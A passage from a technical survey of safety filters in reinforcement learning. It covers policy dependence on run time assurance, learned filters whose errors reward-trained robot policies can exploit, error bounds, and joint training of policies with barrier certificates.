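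The guarantee, which depends on a bound on the model's errors, was also weaker on the real drone. The team measured errors as large as 0.127 but considered the largest ones outliers and gave the filter a bound of 0.052, the mean error plus three standard deviations.

### Docking a spacecraft

Aerospace engineers call a safety filter *run time assurance*. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 policies, partly to see whether the policies came to depend on the filter. They used two learning algorithms, four types of filter and ten random seeds per configuration, and tested each policy 100 times after training.

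One task is to keep a pendulum within one radian of upright. In the other two, one in two dimensions and one in three, a spacecraft starts at rest 100 to 150 m from another and has to come within 20 m of it at no more than 0.2 m/s. The filter enforces a speed limit that falls as the spacecraft approaches, from about 0.41 m/s at 100 m to 0.24 m/s at 20 m. A policy that leaves its braking to the filter therefore arrives only slightly too fast and has to learn only the last bit of braking.

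The table gives the success rates for PPO with a switching filter that simulates a backup controller to check each proposal.

| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | no | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pendulum | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Docking, 2D | no | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Docking, 2D | yes | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Docking, 3D | no | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Docking, 3D | yes | 0.89 | 0.92 |

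The pendulum policies did not need the filter, probably because the reward is highest when the pendulum is upright and at rest, which is also the safest state. In two-dimensional docking, most policies failed without the filter, and training with a penalty reduced the drop in performance but did not eliminate it. In three-dimensional docking, the policies trained with a penalty did not depend on the filter, while those trained without one did badly with or without it.

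Hamilton and colleagues conclude that policies sometimes become dependent on the filter, and that training with one always carries this risk. Some policies became dependent and others did not, even when only the random seed differed. Dependence was more common with PPO than with soft actor-critic (SAC), which can reuse data collected by earlier versions of the policy. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SAC because the docking rewards had been tuned for PPO.

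The penalty in the docking tasks was only 0.001 for each step with an intervention. Even a policy that triggered the filter on all 1,000 steps of the longest episode would lose 1 point, as much as a successful docking earns. The team left testing larger penalties for future work. According to Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Safe Satellite Docking* (2023), a study led by Dunlap, also used a fixed penalty per activation. They count it among the attempts to phase the filter out during training.

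Filters that switch to a backup controller more reliably produced policies that did not depend on the filter than filters that make the smallest possible correction did, and they worked best with a safe set that the designer specified in advance. This is a little surprising, because switching to a backup hides more of the differences between rejected actions. Hamilton and colleagues' explanation is that a switching filter does not intervene until the last moment, so the policy explores more and gathers more varied data.

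The policies that performed best when tested without a filter were also trained without one, in simulation, with a penalty for breaking the constraints. If crashes in training do no harm and the policy will be deployed without a filter, this study gives little reason to train with one. When exploration has to be safe, the study recommends training with a filter and a penalty for interventions.

The paper also criticises how researchers compare safe learning methods. Some studies start only the safe method from easy states, while the ordinary learner has to handle a wider range. When Hamilton and colleagues corrected this and similar inconsistencies, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared. The criticism partly applies to the quadrotor study, in which the versions trained behind the filter reached 80% of their final return up to seven times faster than the fastest version trained without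 it. Only the filtered versions began from certified starting states, which the team found in an ablation to significantly speed up learning.

### Methods that aim to drop the filter

Some researchers use the filter only for training and want a policy that is safe without it. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, give the most explicit guarantee for this. Their method, SAILR, needs a backup policy μ that is reasonably safe from the usual starting states, and a function Q̄(s, a) that estimates the probability of eventual failure if the machine takes action a in state s and then follows μ. (The probability is discounted, so later failures count less.) The filter overrides the proposal when

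Q̄(s, a) − Q̄(s, μ) > η,

that is, when the proposed action is riskier than the backup's own action by more than a threshold η. Because the rule looks only at the difference, it lets the policy explore in states where the backup would probably fail anyway.

When the filter overrides a proposed action, the backup takes control of the real machine, but the training data records the episode as ending there with a reward of −1. Ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the policy receives a penalty and loses all the reward it could still have earned. The best policy in this modified problem never triggers the filter.

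This only works if every state has at least one action the filter would accept. Otherwise a policy could do well by collecting a lot of reward on the way to a state where an override is unavoidable. Wagener and colleagues prove that their rule always leaves such an action, as long as the backup chooses from the same actions as the policy.

Their theorem then bounds the failure probability of the finished policy when it runs without the filter:

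failure probability ≤ Q̄(s₀, μ) + (σ + η)/(1 − γ) + ε.

Here Q̄(s₀, μ) is the estimated risk of the backup from the starting state s₀, σ measures how far the estimate can fall short of the true risk, and γ is the discount factor. The last term, ε, is the gap between the policy's return and the best possible return in the modified problem. The theorem also assumes that failure is permanent and that no reward follows it.

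Small errors can weaken the bound substantially. With γ = 0.99, a threshold of η = 0.001 can add up to 10 percentage points to the failure probability. A policy whose return falls short of the optimum by ε = 0.1, a thousandth of the maximum possible return of 100, can add up to another 10 points. These are worst cases, but nobody can check ε for a neural network policy without knowing the optimum. A larger penalty would reduce the effect of ε, since a more general version of the bound divides ε by the size of the penalty.

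The method can also lower reward, leaving the policy short of the best safe policy by up to 2P/(1 − γ) + ε, where P is the discounted probability that the best safe policy would trigger the filter. In simulated robot tasks with PPO, Wagener and colleagues report that the method produced far fewer unsafe training runs than standard methods, and that the final policies ran safely without interventions.

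Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, tried the idea on a humanoid robot. They train the policy with a CBF filter that can be computed from a formula, without a solver, and add two terms to the reward. One increases with the margin by which the policy's proposed action satisfies the barrier condition, and the other falls from 0 towards −1 as the filter's correction grows.

To separate the effects of the filter from those of the reward terms, a simulated agent was trained to reach a goal among obstacles in two dimensions, and each policy was tested in 1,000 random environments. The last column shows results for a version of the task with random disturbances to the agent's motion.

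| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter | Without filter, with disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward terms | 99.0% | 92.7% | 91.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% | 36.8% |
| Reward terms only | not tested | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% | 55.0% |

The policy trained with only the filter did worse once the filter was removed than the policy trained with no safety measures. It had learned to head for the goal and rely on the filter to avoid obstacles.

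Most of the success without a filter seems to come from the reward terms. Training with the filter as well raised the rate from 91.9% to 92.7%, a gain smaller than the chance variation expected in 1,000 tests. With disturbances the gain was 4.1 points, which is harder to attribute to chance. Training with the filter was also faster and free of violations. But even the policy trained with both failed 73 times in 1,000 without the filter, compared with 10 times with it.

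For the Unitree G1 humanoid robot, the filter used simplified models based on the robot's horizontal velocity for avoiding obstacles and the position of its swinging foot for climbing stairs. The deployed policy ran without a filter. The robot steered around obstacles even when the commanded velocity pointed straight at them, and it climbed indoor stairs with steps up to 30 cm high, where it caught its feet and stumbled when using a policy trained without the CBF terms. It also climbed two kinds of concrete stairs outdoors.

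These are demonstrations, and Yang and colleagues give no failure rate for them. They prove a theorem that bounds how far h can fall during training, when a filter designed for continuous time runs in small discrete steps. The theorem does not cover the policy after the filter is removed.

### A perfect filter costs no achievable return

Oh and colleagues instead recommend keeping the filter in deployment and leaving the policy to handle the task. They base this on a theorem that compares two problems. The safety-critical problem is to find the best policy among those that never reach the failure set. In the filtered problem, the policy can output any action, and the filter determines which action the machine takes.

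Oh and colleagues prove that if the filter is perfect and the policy comes within ε of the best return in the filtered problem, then the policy and filter together come within ε of the best return that any safe policy can achieve. The theorem assumes that

- every episode starts inside the largest controlled-invariant safe set,
- the dynamics, the rewards and the filter do not change over time,
- rewards are bounded, and
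- a perfect filter exists.

The proof is short. In the filtered problem, the best value of a state satisfies

V(s) = max over all proposals a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] },

where s′ is the state after the executed action φ(s, a). The policy chooses a, but the reward and next state depend only on φ(s, a). Every output of a perfect filter is a safe action, and every safe action is an output, since the filter passes it through unchanged. The maximum over all proposals is therefore the maximum over all safe actions. This is exactly the equation for the best value in the safety-critical problem, and it has only one solution, so the two best values are equal. It remains to show that the policy earns the same return in both problems. It does, because the machine executes the same actions in each.

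The maximum in the same equation covers only the actions the filter allows, so a policy loses reward when an overly cautious filter blocks safe actions that would have earned it. If the filter allows unsafe actions, the best filtered policy may use them.

The theorem compares optimal values, so it doesn't contradict the training results in the previous section, where policies with a filter sometimes got stuck far from the optimum. Oh and colleagues also prove that an algorithm that converges on ordinary problems will converge on filtered ones. This applies to methods such as tabular Q-learning, under the usual conditions on exploration and step sizes. Deep reinforcement learning has no general convergence guarantee on ordinary problems, so the proof doesn't give it one on filtered problems.

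Under the theorem, a policy is also no worse for depending on the filter. Two policies with the same executed actions are equally good, even if one proposes those actions itself and the other proposes nonsensical actions that the filter corrects.

Oh and colleagues tested the approach on two tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark. In one, a simulated vehicle drives to a goal among pillars, and in the other it circles as fast as possible inside a walled square. They trained the task policies with SAC. Both filters used a learned fallback policy. One accepted a proposed action if a learned value function rated it as safe. The other simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and accepted it if the vehicle nearly stopped.

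Over five seeds, the simulating filter allowed no violations. The filter with the learned value function allowed some, though fewer than occurred in training without a filter. Both matched the final return of unfiltered SAC, and the simulating filter exceeded it in the circling task. Neither filter is perfect, so the results suggest that the theorem's conclusion can hold approximately. However, the simulating filter achieved zero violations in a setting where its simulation is identical to the environment, so it predicts exactly what the vehicle will do.

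### Filtered policies against an opponent

The theorem is for a single agent. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) extends it to two competing robots, in a framework called S2C (Safety to Competence). In the paper's game, two four-legged Unitree Go2 robots start at opposite ends of a 5.2 by 3 metre field, and the first to reach the other's touchdown line wins. A robot that falls, leaves the field or causes a collision loses immediately.

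In such a game, the best policy depends on what the opponent does. The natural target is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. A policy's *exploitability* is how far its payoff against the worst possible opponent falls below the value of the game, so it is zero at an equilibrium. The term refers here to an opponent exploiting the policy, rather than a policy exploiting its filter.

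Wu and colleagues prove that if both players have perfect filters, an equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium of the original game when both players are limited to safe policies. If a player could gain in the original game by switching to another safe policy, it could propose the same actions in the filtered game. The filter would leave them alone, so the player would gain there too, and the filtered game would not have been in equilibrium. The theorem does not cover opponents that use unsafe policies.

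S2C first trains a filter against a simulated adversary that tries to make the robot fail. It then trains the task policy with that filter in place, and keeps both in deployment. Wu and colleagues compared it with four other methods:

- Early termination ends the episode at a violation.
- The reward penalty subtracts something for each violation.
- Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) limits the expected number of violations in each update.
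- The Lagrangian method adjusts the weight of the penalty automatically.

Each method was tested as trained and again with S2C's filter added in deployment, which makes eight baselines. Every method played every other in the symmetric game and in an asymmetric one, where one robot attacks and the other defends. The table gives average win rates in percent.

| Training method | Symmetric, no filter | Symmetric, filter added | Asymmetric, no filter | Asymmetric, filter added |
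|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early termination | 56.0 | 51.3 | 68.1 | 46.0 |
| Reward penalty | 52.8 | 53.5 | 51.4 | 41.6 |
| CPO | 37.6 | 40.5 | 22.3 | 30.6 |
| Lagrangian | 37.2 | 44.6 | 63.0 | 49.5 |
| S2C (filter in training and deployment) | not tested | 76.5 | not tested | 77.5 |

In the symmetric game, adding the filter made the baselines safer but hardly more successful. The Lagrangian method, for example, completed 91.5% of games without a violation, up from 69.1%. In the asymmetric game, the filter reduced the win rates of three of the four baselines by 10 to 22 points. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies had never trained with the filter, so they kept proposing unsafe actions and the filter kept interrupting them. A policy can therefore perform worse if someone removes a filter it trained with or adds one it didn't.

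The tournament did not test S2C policies with their filter removed, so it can't show how much they depend on the filter. The learned filter is also imperfect, since S2C still broke a rule in 10% of symmetric games and 12% of asymmetric ones.

Exploitability here is the share of games that the strongest opponent in the tournament won minus the share it lost. It was 0.11 against S2C and between 0.54 and 0.75 against the baselines. The tournament included unfiltered opponents, so S2C also held up against some that did not play safely. But the true worst opponent could be stronger than any in the tournament, and one trained specifically to beat S2C would be a harder test.

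On real hardware, a robot using each method played ten rounds as attacker and ten as defender against a human. With S2C, it succeeded in seven rounds in each role. With early termination, the best of the four unfiltered methods, it succeeded in five as attacker and six as defender. With so few rounds, the difference between S2C and early termination could easily be chance, though CPO failed in all twenty.

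### What each choice costs

Keeping the filter takes computing time. In the quadrotor study, a training step took 2.3 ms without any of the filter's modifications and 11.6 to 14.6 ms with all of them. In the more detailed simulation for the real drone, where each step was already slow, the difference was only about 2 ms. In deployment, learned filters can be fast enough to run on the robot's own computer. On the Go2, the policy and filter together ran there 50 times a second.

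A harder problem than speed is that a filter may need information the robot doesn't have. The simulated filter for the G1's stair climbing needs the distance from the foot to the next step, which the simulator knows. The real robot climbed without seeing the stairs, using only its sense of its own body, so it would have needed a perception system to run the same filter in deployment. This is a good reason to use a filter only in training.

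If a policy depends on its filter, the filter becomes a single point of failure. A software crash, a missed deadline or a bad state estimate then leaves the system both unsafe and unable to do its task, as happened to the quadrotor at α = 0.1. A designer can reduce this risk without removing the filter. In the quadrotor study, raising α from 1 to 10 made the average return independent of the filter and lowered the filtered return only from 214.1 to 210.7, well within the spread of about 14 points. At α = 100, the drop was 11.7 points. In CBF-RL's navigation test, the best result also came from a policy that had learned to avoid obstacles and still ran with a filter.

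Some designs deliberately rely on the filter for their performance. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), the policy chooses both an action and how long to wait before the next one, with the aim of communicating as rarely as possible. Disabling the filter and its penalty shortened the average interval from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 on a cart with a pole, and from 0.281 to 0.222 on a quadrotor. The cart and the quadrotor also strayed much further from their targets.

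Removing the filter gives up the guarantee that comes with a sound certificate. Tests of the unfiltered policy provide evidence only for the kinds of starting states and disturbances they include. If a policy passes n independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate under those conditions could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For the 100 episodes in which Hamilton and colleagues tested each pendulum policy, that is 3%.

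This argument is weaker when the filter is learned. Neither the value-function filter of Oh and colleagues nor the filter in S2C had a proof, and both allowed violations. Removing such a filter loses a measured reduction in failures, such as the Lagrangian method's improvement from 69% to 92% of games without a violation, but not a proven guarantee.

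## How reward optimisation finds the errors of a learned filter

Suppose the car's filter is learned from data that imply a braking limit of 2 m/s², although the brakes deliver only 1 m/s². The car can avoid the wall as long as d ≥ v²/2, but the filter accepts every state where d ≥ v²/4. In this simplified example, the filter passes every proposed action unchanged while its condition holds and brakes fully once it fails.

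At 2 m/s the filter accepts any distance of 1 m or more, but the car needs 2 m to stop. Distances from 1 m to just under 2 m are therefore false-safe, meaning the filter accepts them although no action can prevent a crash. If the filter starts to brake 1 m from the wall, the car hits the wall at about 1.4 m/s. At a speed of v m/s, the false-safe range is v²/4 metres wide, which is 6 cm at 0.5 m/s and 4 m at 4 m/s.

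A random driver seldom enters this strip. Suppose the car starts at rest 10 m from the wall, cannot reverse, and gets a random acceleration between −1 and +1 m/s² every tenth of a second. Most of the accelerations cancel out, so after ten seconds the car has covered about 3 m on average and is moving at about half a metre per second. Perhaps one run in a hundred gets close enough to the wall to enter the strip, so an engineer who tested the filter this way would see almost no crashes.

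Now let a policy earn more reward the sooner it reaches a line 1 m from the wall. Full acceleration at every step is the best proposal under either filter, but the outcomes differ:

| Filter | Starts braking at | Time to the line | Speed at the line | Speed at the wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct limit (1 m/s²) | 5.0 m | 4.9 s | 1.4 m/s | 0 |
| Learned limit (2 m/s²) | 3.3 m | 4.4 s | 2.9 m/s | 2.6 m/s |

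A policy that stays out of the strip needs at least 4.9 seconds to reach the line. The filter's error lets a policy save half a second by crossing the strip, so a policy trained for speed will learn to cross it in every run.

This depends on how much reward the policy loses by crashing. If the crash penalty is large, or the policy could still earn a lot of reward after the line, it could learn to stay out of the strip, though it would have to crash many times first. But designers often leave crashes out of the reward because the filter is supposed to prevent them. *FAITH* (2026), for example, trains the task policy on task reward alone.

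The policy also learns better in the strip of false-safe states than in states where the filter intervenes. When the filter corrects proposals, action aliasing hides the differences between them. In a false-safe state the filter passes every proposal through, so the policy gets a clear signal about which action earns more reward.

### Why a small average error says little

The car's filter misjudges 2.7% of states drawn uniformly from speeds of 0 to 4 m/s and distances of 0 to 50 m, but the fast policy passes through this misjudged region on every run.

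The policy generally visits a different distribution of states from the one used to train the filter. Let C be the largest ratio, over all states, between how often the policy visits a state and how often that state appears in the training data. The share of the policy's time spent in false-safe states is then at most C times their share of the data. With C = 50, false-safe states that make up 1% of the data could take up as much as 50% of the policy's time. If the policy reaches states that the data never contained, C is infinite and the average error gives no bound.

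Reward also affects which errors matter. If a filter blocks 99 of 100 unsafe shortcuts that would each raise the return, a policy that tries one at random gets through 1% of the time, but a policy that keeps training will eventually find the open shortcut and take it every time. If the filter wrongly blocks a safe action, the policy loses some reward but nothing crashes, and if a false-safe region gives no reward, training does not steer the policy there. The errors that a trained policy runs into are therefore a biased sample, weighted towards dangerous errors that raise the return.

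He and colleagues trained a network to predict the motion of a simulated vehicle among obstacles, with a mean squared error of 0.00024. They then built a neural barrier function and a filter on top of this model. Despite the model's small average error, 21% of runs broke a constraint when the vehicle started from states that the filter rated as safe and followed a simple controller that only steered towards the target. The team attributes this to the model's errors compounding with those of the barrier function.

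### One-step safety layers

The one-step layer of Dalal and colleagues can let a policy into false-safe states even if the layer's network is exact, because it guarantees only that the safety signal will respect its limit at the next step. This guarantee assumes that some available action can keep the signal within its limit and that only one constraint binds.

When the car travels at 2 m/s with a time step of 0.1 s, the layer's false-safe strip runs from about 20 cm to 2 m. More data will not shrink it, because the network already predicts the next step correctly. A fixed margin of 0.5 m protects the car only up to 1 m/s. The random driver above usually stays below that speed, but a policy trained for speed exceeds it.

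Dalal and colleagues reported violation-free training on tasks where actions take effect quickly, so their result is weak evidence about machines with a lot of momentum.

### Safety critics used as gates

A learned critic can look further ahead than one step. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, introduced a method called SQRL, in which a safety critic estimates the probability of a later failure:

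Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)].

I(s) is 1 in a failure state and 0 elsewhere, and γ is a discount factor. At each step, the method samples several actions from the policy, discards those whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold ε, and chooses among the rest according to the policy's probabilities. If no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. Recovery RL, a related method, switches to a separately trained recovery policy when the risk is too high.

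SQRL trains the critic on an easier task where failures are acceptable, and then uses it to protect the policy while it learns a harder one. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that all policies during this second phase keep their discounted failure probability below ε. The proof assumes that

- the critic is exact,
- the first phase covered every state and action that occurs in the second,
- any transition into a failure state has either zero probability or a probability above ε, and
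- every state outside the failure set has an action that can lead to another such state.

The last assumption is false for the car. Just before it hits the wall, the car has not failed yet, but no action can save it. The second assumption is false whenever reward leads the policy to new states.

Even the exact guarantee has a gap, because it covers a discounted probability. With γ = 0.9, a crash that is certain to happen in 20 steps counts as only 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, so a gate with a threshold of 0.2 allows the action. The gate doesn't reject actions until the crash is 15 steps away, and by then it may be too late.

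The critic's estimate also depends on what the policy does after the action being evaluated. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that a critic trained on data from early, reckless policies is too pessimistic, because even a careful action looks dangerous if reckless ones follow it. They therefore train it on recent episodes of the gated policy. Conversely, if the task policy becomes more reckless than the one that produced the data, the old estimates are too optimistic.

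SQRL reduced failures in experiments but did not eliminate them. On a simulated navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the agent fell in about 1% of the time while learning. A simulated four-legged robot first learned to walk at 0.3 m/s and then had to reach 0.4 m/s. It fell about 5% of the time during the second phase, and about three times as often without the critic. When a robot hand had to rotate a cube, SQRL dropped the cube least often of all the methods compared, but ordinary soft actor-critic (SAC) performed the task better.

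The navigation task also shows how a policy takes as much risk as a gate allows. At ε = 0.05, the agent took the long way around the pits. At ε = 0.2, it went straight between them, even though random noise disturbed its movements. That was the intended trade-off, not an error in the critic. But if a critic underestimates the risk of a route, a policy will take that route for the same reason.

### Reachability values learned without a model

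A reachability critic estimates the worst safety margin under the best avoiding actions, so its correct value does not depend on the task policy. In *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision*, Chen, Francis and colleagues (2021) compared this kind of critic with two that estimate failure probability, one of them trained with SQRL's rule. They trained all three on the same random actions in two systems with known safe sets, a particle with limited acceleration and a simplified car that moves at constant speed. They scored each critic by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen safe state above a randomly chosen unsafe one. The reachability critic scored close to 1 on both systems, while SQRL's rule did reasonably well only on the particle. The reachability critic had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on the distance to failure at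 every step, while the others were trained only on whether a failure occurred.

AUROC is an average over sampled states, so a high value, like a low average error, doesn't rule out errors at particular states. In navigation tasks with obstacles, the team's method produced far fewer violations than three standard reinforcement learning baselines. Errors in the network caused the remaining violations, which became rarer as training went on.

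*Deep QP Safety Filter* (Kim and Kim, 2026) presents a learned reachability filter that corrects actions smoothly instead of switching to a fallback policy. One network estimates the safety value V, and another estimates how fast V changes for each action. The filter then solves the usual quadratic program, requiring that V fall no faster than α times its current value. The method needs only the machine's transitions and a measured constraint signal, without a model of the machine.

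If the networks fit their training targets exactly, the learned value converges to the true one, because each training update is a contraction. With the other network held fixed, an update multiplies the distance between two candidate value functions by at most κ = exp(−λδt), where δt is the time step and λ sets the discount. Real networks miss their targets by some amount e, and a standard argument then bounds the final error by e/(1 − κ), about 10e at the start of training. But a discounted value is not quite the reachability value, so Kim and Kim reduce λ during training until it is a thousand times smaller. This brings the learned value closer to the reachability value but raises the bound to about 10,000e.

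Kim and Kim trained the filter by passing random inputs through it. Its training objective contains no task reward, so it can be reused for different tasks, but the training data may not resemble what a reward-trained policy will do. On a particle problem with a known solution, the learned value matched the true one for time steps from 0.005 to 0.1 s. They also tested the filter with PPO on tasks whose rewards conflict with safety. In one, a cart balancing a double pendulum earned more the further it moved from the centre, while the constraint limited how far it could go. They report significantly fewer failures during training and faster learning than with the baselines.

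In a million calls after training, the quadratic program always had a solution on three of the systems, and had none in 0.23% of calls on a simulated hopping robot. But the program can have a solution even in a false-safe state. For example, if a control barrier function with α = 1 uses the car's wrong braking limit, then at 3 m/s and 4 m from the wall the program requires a deceleration of 0.83 m/s². The brakes can deliver that, but the car needs 4.5 m to stop even at full braking.

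### The same filter under different policies

To test whether reward training leads a policy to a filter's errors, one would compare a random policy, an untrained network and a trained one under the same fixed filter. Few studies have done anything like this.

Chen and colleagues built a fixed filter from a simplified car model and tested it in a simulator of the Thruxton racing circuit. They added a safety margin to make up for what the model leaves out, and chose its size by testing the filter with a driver that acted at random. This driver completed 0.5% of a lap without the filter and more than 80% with the filter and a margin of at least 4.2 m.

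A SAC policy trained behind the same filter completed close to 80% of a lap at the start of training, when it was still essentially random, against just over 5% without the filter. This share fell as training went on. The policy learned to drive faster and to avoid triggering the filter, which braked hard whenever it intervened. At the higher speeds, the filter braked fully and steered towards the centre line, which made the car lose traction and spin.

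Reward training therefore took the policy from states where the filter worked to states where it failed. This fits the definition of exploitation used here and closely resembles the example of the car and the wall. However, the filter was derived from a model, not learned. The experiment also doesn't show that the policy did anything more specific than drive fast, and a fast driver trained another way might have failed just as often.

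He and colleagues tested learned filters with several controllers. They compared the filter built on a learned dynamics model with their direct filter, which scores each state-action pair without such a model. The table gives the percentage of runs without a violation, from 141 starting states that both filters rated as safe.

| Controller | No filter | Filter with learned model | Direct filter |
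|---|---|---|---|
| Steers towards the target only | 58.2 | 79.4 | 100 |
| Also steers away from obstacles | 81.6 | 80.9 | 100 |
| DDPG, no safety penalty | 70.9 | 79.4 | 96.5 |
| DDPG with safety penalty | 82.3 | 89.4 | 100 |

Only the DDPG policy, which was trained purely for task performance, got past the direct filter, in 5 of 141 runs. This is suggestive, but five failures against none could still be chance. The policy had also trained without the filter, so it could not have learned where the filter was wrong. Visits to unusual states explain the difference better than exploitation does.

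A third study, *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025), found a failure in the fallback. One policy steers a cart with a pole towards goals, and a safety policy takes over when the estimated risk is too high. In one failed episode, the safety policy took over before the mistake but could not save the cart. The paper attributes this to the goal policy heading for states that the safety policy seldom visited during its own training. The filter detected the danger but overestimated what the safety policy could still do.

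None of these experiments shows a policy training behind a frozen learned filter and gradually finding its errors. This would be fairly simple to test on a system whose true safe set is known, such as the two that Chen and colleagues used. Researchers could freeze the filter, save the policy at regular intervals during training, and count how often each saved version enters false-safe states. Until someone does this, the argument that policies exploit learned filters relies mainly on the theory and the racing experiment.

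### Margins and ensembles

The simplest defence is a safety margin, which raises the value a state needs before the filter accepts it. With an extra metre of required distance, the car's filter with the wrong braking limit is safe up to 2 m/s, but at 4 m/s it would need an extra 4 m. A margin that an engineer has tuned on slow drivers is therefore too small for a fast one, as happened at Thruxton. A larger margin can slow the car. With the 4.2 m margin, the SAC policy started out at less than 10 km/h.

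A CBF's constant α also acts as a margin. With the wrong limit and α = 1, the filter requires full braking at a distance of v²/4 + v/2. This is early enough below 2 m/s but too late above it, so tests at low speed would not reveal the error.

*Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) describes a filter learned with standard reinforcement learning, with a threshold that designers tune to compensate for errors. The filter worked on a real soft silicone limb despite a large gap between simulation and reality, but it has no guarantee when the learned values are imperfect.

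A second defence is to train several critics and use the most pessimistic estimate. Training a reachability critic involves picking the action with the highest estimated value, which tends to select overestimates. Kim and Kim use the lower of two value estimates for this reason, and *FAITH* recommends ensembles to make its safety critic more accurate. Kim and Kim don't compare their method with a single network, so their results don't show how many violations the second network prevents.

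Ensembles work best against errors that differ between networks. If all the training data came from slow driving, all the networks may learn the same wrong braking limit. Disagreement can warn of unfamiliar states, but the estimate may be wrong even when the networks agree.

### Better data and refitting

Errors near the edge of the safe set do the most damage, so some methods collect more data there. During its first training phase, SQRL samples actions whose estimated risk is just below the threshold, because these are the most informative about where the boundary lies. *FAITH* keeps unsafe and near-boundary transitions in its training data as the policy changes, so that the critic does not forget them once the policy has learned to avoid them.

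Another option is to keep updating the filter as the policy changes. Chen and colleagues compared their fixed filter with one that learned from camera images and was updated throughout training. The updated filter used a smaller margin of 3 m, recovered smoothly from marginal states, and avoided the extreme caution and the spins. This supports updating the filter, but the two filters also differed in their inputs and in how they brought the car back to safety, so the updates may not explain all of the improvement.

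The filter has to be refitted as the policy changes. The policy moves into a new region, some runs fail there, the filter is retrained on those failures, and the policy moves on to the next region that the filter still accepts. Each correction therefore requires some violations. For their own filter, He and colleagues acknowledge that collecting training data inevitably breaks constraints, and they suggest using a simulator.

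A simulator can also be wrong, particularly if it is learned. *When World Models Lie* (2026) examines filters trained entirely inside a learned world model, a network that predicts how the environment will respond. Such a filter has blind spots wherever the model's predictions are wrong. The paper proposes adjusting the filter during operation, using the model's prediction errors.

### Bounding the damage from a given error

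These defences make errors smaller or rarer. He et al. instead prove a bound on how far the machine can leave the safe set when the filter has an error of a given size, a property they call error-to-state safety. The bound holds for any task policy, including one trained on reward to exploit the filter where it is weakest.

In their notation, a state is safe if B ≤ 0. The certificate must guarantee that, for some β below 1, every state has an action that makes the next value of B at most βB. If the machine has strayed slightly outside the safe set, this action moves it back towards it. The filter accepts action u in state x if Q(x, u) ≤ 0, where Q(x, u) is at least B(next state)/β.

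Suppose that the learned version of Q is off by at most ε at every state and action. The designer relaxes the filter so that it accepts any action with a learned value of up to (1 + β)ε/(1 − β). He and colleagues show that B then never exceeds 2βε/(1 − β), in two steps:

1. If B is at or below this limit, the best action has a true Q of at most B, and so a learned value of at most B + ε. That is within the relaxed threshold, so the filter always has an action to accept.
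2. Any action it accepts has a true Q of at most (1 + β)ε/(1 − β) + ε = 2ε/(1 − β). The next value of B is at most β times that, which is the limit again.

The machine can exceed the boundary by 2ε with β = 0.5, by 18ε with β = 0.9, and by 198ε with β = 0.99. To keep the machine within the real constraint, the designer tightens the constraint by this amount before building the certificate. Relaxing the filter without tightening the constraint would keep the filter working but let the machine into unsafe states.

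The exact certificate gives the car no protection under the theorem. Under full braking the spare distance stays constant, so the car can never regain lost margin. This corresponds to β = 1, where the bound is infinite. A more cautious certificate, such as d − v², leaves some braking in reserve and lets a moving car recover. He and colleagues also exclude filters learned by reinforcement learning from the theorem, because the reachability value these filters approximate has β = 1. The filter in their table was learned this way, so the guarantee did not cover its good results.

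The theorem also requires ε to be the largest error anywhere, not the average. For the car with the wrong braking limit, the error in h averages 1.3 m over speeds from 0 to 4 m/s but reaches 4 m at 4 m/s. He and colleagues found that, for a version of their filter learned from an expert controller, the required inequalities held with ε = 0.083 at every training sample. With β = 0.1, this requires tightening the constraint by 0.184, and they used 0.2. They conclude from the samples that the inequalities hold over the whole state space with high probability. But that probability applies to states drawn in the same way as the samples, so a small region could still have larger errors, and a policy trained for reward may spend much of its time there.

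## Training a policy and its barrier certificate together

Most of the learned filters described so far were trained separately from the task policy, so the policy can move into states that the filter's training data did not cover. Several research groups instead train the policy and its certificate together so that the two fit each other.

Joint training also solves a more basic problem. A finished policy may have no certificate at all. Suppose the car's policy always brakes at 0.5 m/s² until the car stops. From 2 m/s it needs 4 m to do so. If the car is allowed to start 3 m from the wall at that speed, it will crash from there, so no function can meet the barrier conditions.

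Now let training change the policy as well. Say the policy brakes at b m/s² and the certificate has the form h = d − cv². The rate of change of h is then −v(1 − 2bc), which leaves two requirements:

- h is non-negative at the starting state if c ≤ 0.75.
- h does not fall while the car brakes if 2bc ≥ 1.

With b fixed at 0.5, c would have to be at least 1, which violates the starting condition. With b = 0.8, any c between 0.625 and 0.75 works.

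### The joint loss

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates*, use a typical loss. It adds up four terms over sampled states:

| Term | Sampled states | Networks it changes |
|---|---|---|
| max(0, m − h) | starting states | certificate |
| max(0, m + h) | failure set | certificate |
| max(0, m − ḣ − αh) | states where h ≥ 0 | certificate and policy |
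| η‖π(s) − u_ref(s)‖ | all states | policy |

The margin m is 0.01 and the weight η is 0.1. The reference action u_ref comes from a conventional controller that steers towards the goal without accounting for the other robots. The first three terms are zero when the barrier conditions hold at every sampled state by at least m.

The third term connects the two networks, because ḣ = ∇h(s) · f(s, π(s)), where f is the dynamics. At a state that violates the rate condition, the gradient for the policy's weights is

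−∇θπ(s) · ∂f/∂u · ∇h(s),

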